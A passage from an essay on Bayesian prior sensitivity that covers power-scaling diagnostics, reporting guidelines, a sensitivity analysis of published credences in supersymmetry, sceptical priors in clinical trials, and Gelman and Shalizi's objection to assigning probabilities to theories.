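A statistical model may have dozens of parameters, and trying several priors for each would take too long. Kallioinen and colleagues automate the check by raising the prior to a power α close to 1. Values of α above 1 strengthen the prior, and values below 1 weaken it. If the prior is a bell curve, its centre stays the same and its standard deviation is divided by √α. They also raise the likelihood to a power close to 1, which is roughly like adding or removing data.

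Suppose the prior is centred at 0 with a standard deviation of 2.5, and the data give an estimate of 5 with a standard error of 1. The posterior is then centred at 4.3. Setting α to 2 moves the centre to 3.8, and setting it to 0.5 moves it to 4.6. Reducing the weight of the EUPHRATES data from 75 to 50 per cent is the same operation with α set to two thirds.

The method is fast because it reuses the original calculation. Statistical software usually represents a posterior with thousands of random draws. To estimate the posterior under a scaled prior, Kallioinen and colleagues multiply the weight of each draw by its prior density raised to the power α − 1. The software warns the analyst if a few draws get so much weight that the estimate becomes unreliable.

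The diagnostic measures how far the posterior moves, on a scale from 0 to 1, for each doubling of α. Kallioinen and colleagues suggest 0.05 as a warning level, which is equivalent to shifting a standard bell curve by about 0.3 standard deviations. Comparing the effects of the prior and the likelihood helps identify the cause of a high value.

| Posterior responds to the prior | Posterior responds to the likelihood | Likely cause |
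|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | The data dominate |
| Yes | Yes | The prior and the data conflict |
| Yes | Hardly | The data are weak compared with the prior |

One of their examples predicts body fat from age, height, weight and ten other measurements. The effect of each measurement had the same prior, centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. The results looked normal, but the effect of wrist size scored 0.12 for the prior and 0.09 for the likelihood, which indicates a conflict between the two. Wrists vary much less than waists, so a centimetre of wrist goes with a larger difference in body fat, and the shared prior had wrongly pulled that effect towards zero. After the researchers adjusted each prior to the spread of its measurement, the estimated wrist effect changed from −1.45 to −1.86 and the warning disappeared.

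In another example, the measurements of 200 Swiss banknotes separated the genuine notes from the forgeries perfectly. Perfect separation sets no upper limit on how strongly each measurement predicts forgery. The prior therefore has to supply that limit, and the warning would remain whatever prior the analyst chose.

Power-scaling can miss ways in which a conclusion depends on the prior. It leaves a flat prior unchanged, because a constant raised to any power is still constant, and it cannot move the centre of a bell curve. It also tests only small changes. In a study of a treatment for ear infections, an unreasonable prior for one parameter changed the estimates of the others, but the diagnostic flagged only the parameter with the bad prior. Kallioinen and colleagues also caution against adjusting priors until the warnings stop. A prior chosen deliberately, from real knowledge, may be worth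 keeping even if it triggers a warning.

The method also applies to a single credence, with the prior odds raised to the power α. For A's prior of 0.10 in supersymmetry, the final credence rises from 0.61 to 0.70 when α is 0.8 and falls to 0.47 when α is 1.25. A fairly small change to the prior can therefore change whether A finds supersymmetry more probable than not.

### What reporting guidelines require

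Barlow advises physicists never to quote a result from only one prior. He compares a prior flat in a quantity with one flat in its logarithm for three measurements of increasing uncertainty. Switching to the logarithmic prior moves the most probable value from 3 to 2.9 for a measurement of 3 ± 0.5, from 4 to 3.7 for 4 ± 1, and from 5 to 4 for 5 ± 2. Barlow concludes that when the results differ this much, the data are too weak to settle the matter.

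The psychologist John Kruschke published a fuller set of guidelines in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2021. He asks researchers to justify their priors, check what data those priors would predict, and repeat the analysis with other defensible priors. If they base a decision on the probability of a hypothesis, he also asks them to do a reverse Bayes calculation and report the lowest prior probability that would still lead to the same decision. He wants the data and code published so that readers can try priors the researchers did not consider.

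The code can matter even when a paper prints all its inputs. Dawid and Wells leave out the separation of scales after the collider, but the sentence in their preprint that explains this gives it the label for proton decay. A reader who followed the label would leave out proton decay and calculate a final credence of 0.48 for A, not 0.61.

### Reports on theories that are hard to test

Such guidelines assume that most of the uncertainty is about parameters inside a model. For a theory such as supersymmetry, much of the uncertainty is about explanations nobody has proposed, and new data may not arrive for decades. A report on such a theory therefore needs additional information.

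A report should describe each attitude in words and in numbers. The word "pessimistic" is vague until readers know that C gives a probability of 1 in 20 to an overlooked explanation of a striking coincidence. But if the report gave only numbers, readers could not tell that several of them express the same judgement about physicists, so they could not check whether the agent applies it consistently.

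A report should give the probability of unconceived explanations in its results as well as its assumptions. For example, if the Standard Model alone is viable, C's probability for an unconceived explanation of the converging couplings rises from 0.05 to 0.98. Averaged over all four core theories, C's final probability that physicists have missed an explanation of the couplings is 0.66. C's low credence in supersymmetry therefore depends on a fairly confident belief in an explanation nobody has thought of, so it is far from a neutral suspension of judgement.

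A report should give changes in credence as much space as the credences themselves, because readers who reject an agent's prior may still accept how far the evidence moved it. Odds are better than probabilities for reporting these changes, since a fall from 0.82 to 0.61 is hard to compare directly with a fall from 0.22 to 0.19.

Analysts should vary the inputs one at a time and then together. Varying them one at a time shows which judgement matters most, but it can make a conclusion look safer than it is if several doubtful judgements favour the same side.

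Likelihoods for the next experiment should be on record before it reports, so that nobody can adjust them in hindsight.

### A model report on supersymmetry

The draft below applies these recommendations to Dawid and Wells's model. The priors and the credences before and after the collider come from their paper, and the other figures follow from their inputs.

> The question is how likely low-energy supersymmetry is to be viable, meaning that it agrees with all experiments up to about 1,000 TeV. The only possibilities are the Standard Model alone, supersymmetry alone, unification alone, and supersymmetry and unification together. Supersymmetry and unification are independent before the evidence is considered, and each unconceived explanation accounts for only one finding. A thinks that physicists seldom overlook a good explanation. B thinks they overlook one about as often as an untested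 new theory succeeds. C thinks this happens twice as often as B thinks, and also expects fewer new theories to succeed.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior for supersymmetry | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Prior for unification | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Prior for an unconceived explanation of the couplings | 0.0125 | 0.025 | 0.05 |
| Credence in supersymmetry before the collider | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
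| Credence in supersymmetry after the collider | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.19 |
| Odds after the collider divided by odds before | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.85 |
| Prior for supersymmetry needed to end at 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Final probability of an unconceived explanation of the couplings | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.66 |

> The collider's failure to find supersymmetry lowers everyone's odds, and A's fall the most. All the remaining credence in supersymmetry is in split versions, most of whose particles are too heavy for the collider to produce. Two likelihoods that support the higher credences are open to doubt. If the absence of proton decay is as likely under unification without supersymmetry as under unification with it, A ends at 0.27 and C at 0.11. If split versions get a tenth of supersymmetry's prior probability instead of half, A ends at 0.23 and C at 0.05. With both changes, A ends at 0.07 and C at 0.02.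 Another likelihood may be too unfavourable to supersymmetry, because many physicists think that the measured couplings can unify only with it. If their convergence would be as accidental under unification without supersymmetry as under the Standard Model alone, A ends at 0.86 and C at 0.23. With the original likelihoods, A gives a discovery in further searches at the collider a probability of 0.06, and C gives it 0.02. The probability that those searches find nothing is 0.9 if supersymmetry is viable and 1 if it is not, so another failure would lower A only to 0.58 and C to 0.18.

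The draft makes the published credences look less secure. A and C differ greatly, but changing the likelihoods moves A over an even wider range, from 0.07 to 0.86. Physicists who want to narrow the disagreement would therefore benefit from studying proton decay and the couplings in theories without supersymmetry, as well as arguing about optimism.

### When a few priors agree too easily

Getting the same answer from several priors is weak evidence that a result is robust if the priors hardly differ. *Percutaneous Left Atrial Appendage Occlusion Versus Oral Anticoagulation in Atrial Fibrillation* compares a heart implant with blood-thinning drugs. It uses a sceptical prior centred on no difference and an enthusiastic one centred on a 20 per cent reduction in risk, both with a standard deviation of 0.5 on a logarithmic scale. These priors overlap so much that the enthusiastic one still gives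 a probability of 0.33 that the implant is no better than the drugs, and the sceptical one gives the same probability that the implant reduces risk by at least 20 per cent.

The priors in *Awake Prone Positioning in Patients With COVID-19 Respiratory Failure*, a trial of having patients lie on their fronts, are much further apart. The stronger optimist expects the treatment to halve the odds of a bad outcome and gives harm a probability of 5 per cent. The stronger sceptic is 95 per cent sure that the treatment changes the odds by a factor of less than 1.5 in either direction, and gives halving them a probability of about 1 in 2,800. A conclusion that both accepted would be much more impressive.

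A prior labelled "sceptical" may therefore not test a result severely, so readers need to see what each prior implies. Researchers can also follow a fixed rule, like the one from 1994, or ask actual critics for their priors. With reverse Bayes, they can search for the prior that would overturn the result rather than having to think of it themselves. Calculating bounds over a whole set of priors serves the same purpose.

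### Should theories get probabilities at all?

Gelman and Shalizi (2011) raise a more basic objection in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*. They argue that the probability that a model is true is a poor end point for an analysis, however well it is reported. In the social sciences, which they know best, everyone agrees that every model is false, and enough data would refute any of them. Finding the most probable model does not reveal what is wrong with it. They recommend using Bayes's theorem to fit a model, then simulating data from it and looking for differences from the real data.

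Their example concerns income and voting in the United States. They first assumed that some states are more Republican than others but that income has the same effect everywhere. Graphs of the survey data showed that this model fitted badly, so they let the effect of income vary by state. They then found that rich and poor voters differ much more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. The improved model failed after the 2008 election, and they extended it again. They never calculated the probability that any of these models was true.

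This objection raises the same problem as the catch-all hypothesis. An ideal Bayesian who spreads all their probability over a list of models is certain that one of them is exactly right, but the scientist using the method doesn't believe this. No reporting format can fix the problem, because if every model on the list is badly wrong, a sceptic and an enthusiast can still agree on a posterior that doesn't describe reality.

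Dawid and Wells can partly answer the objection that every model is false, because they ask whether a theory is viable rather than true, and a strictly false theory can still be viable. The objection is also more convincing for surveys of voters than for particle physics, where the Standard Model has passed an enormous number of precise tests.

Checking a model also requires data. No experiment can yet test split supersymmetry's predictions about its heavy particles, but physicists still have to decide whether to work on the theory, and committees have to decide whether to pay for a collider. They will act on some estimate of the theory's prospects. An explicit estimate is easier to criticise than an unspoken one, which is a good reason to calculate such probabilities, though not to treat them as measurements.

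Gelman and Shalizi regard the prior as part of the model, so it too should be tested against the data. For the supersymmetry model, the test is how well each agent's complete set of priors predicted the five findings that count after the collider. The findings' joint probability was about 0.0019 under A's priors and 0.0017 under C's. The Bayes factor is therefore only 1.1, so these findings give almost no reason to prefer A's optimism to C's pessimism.
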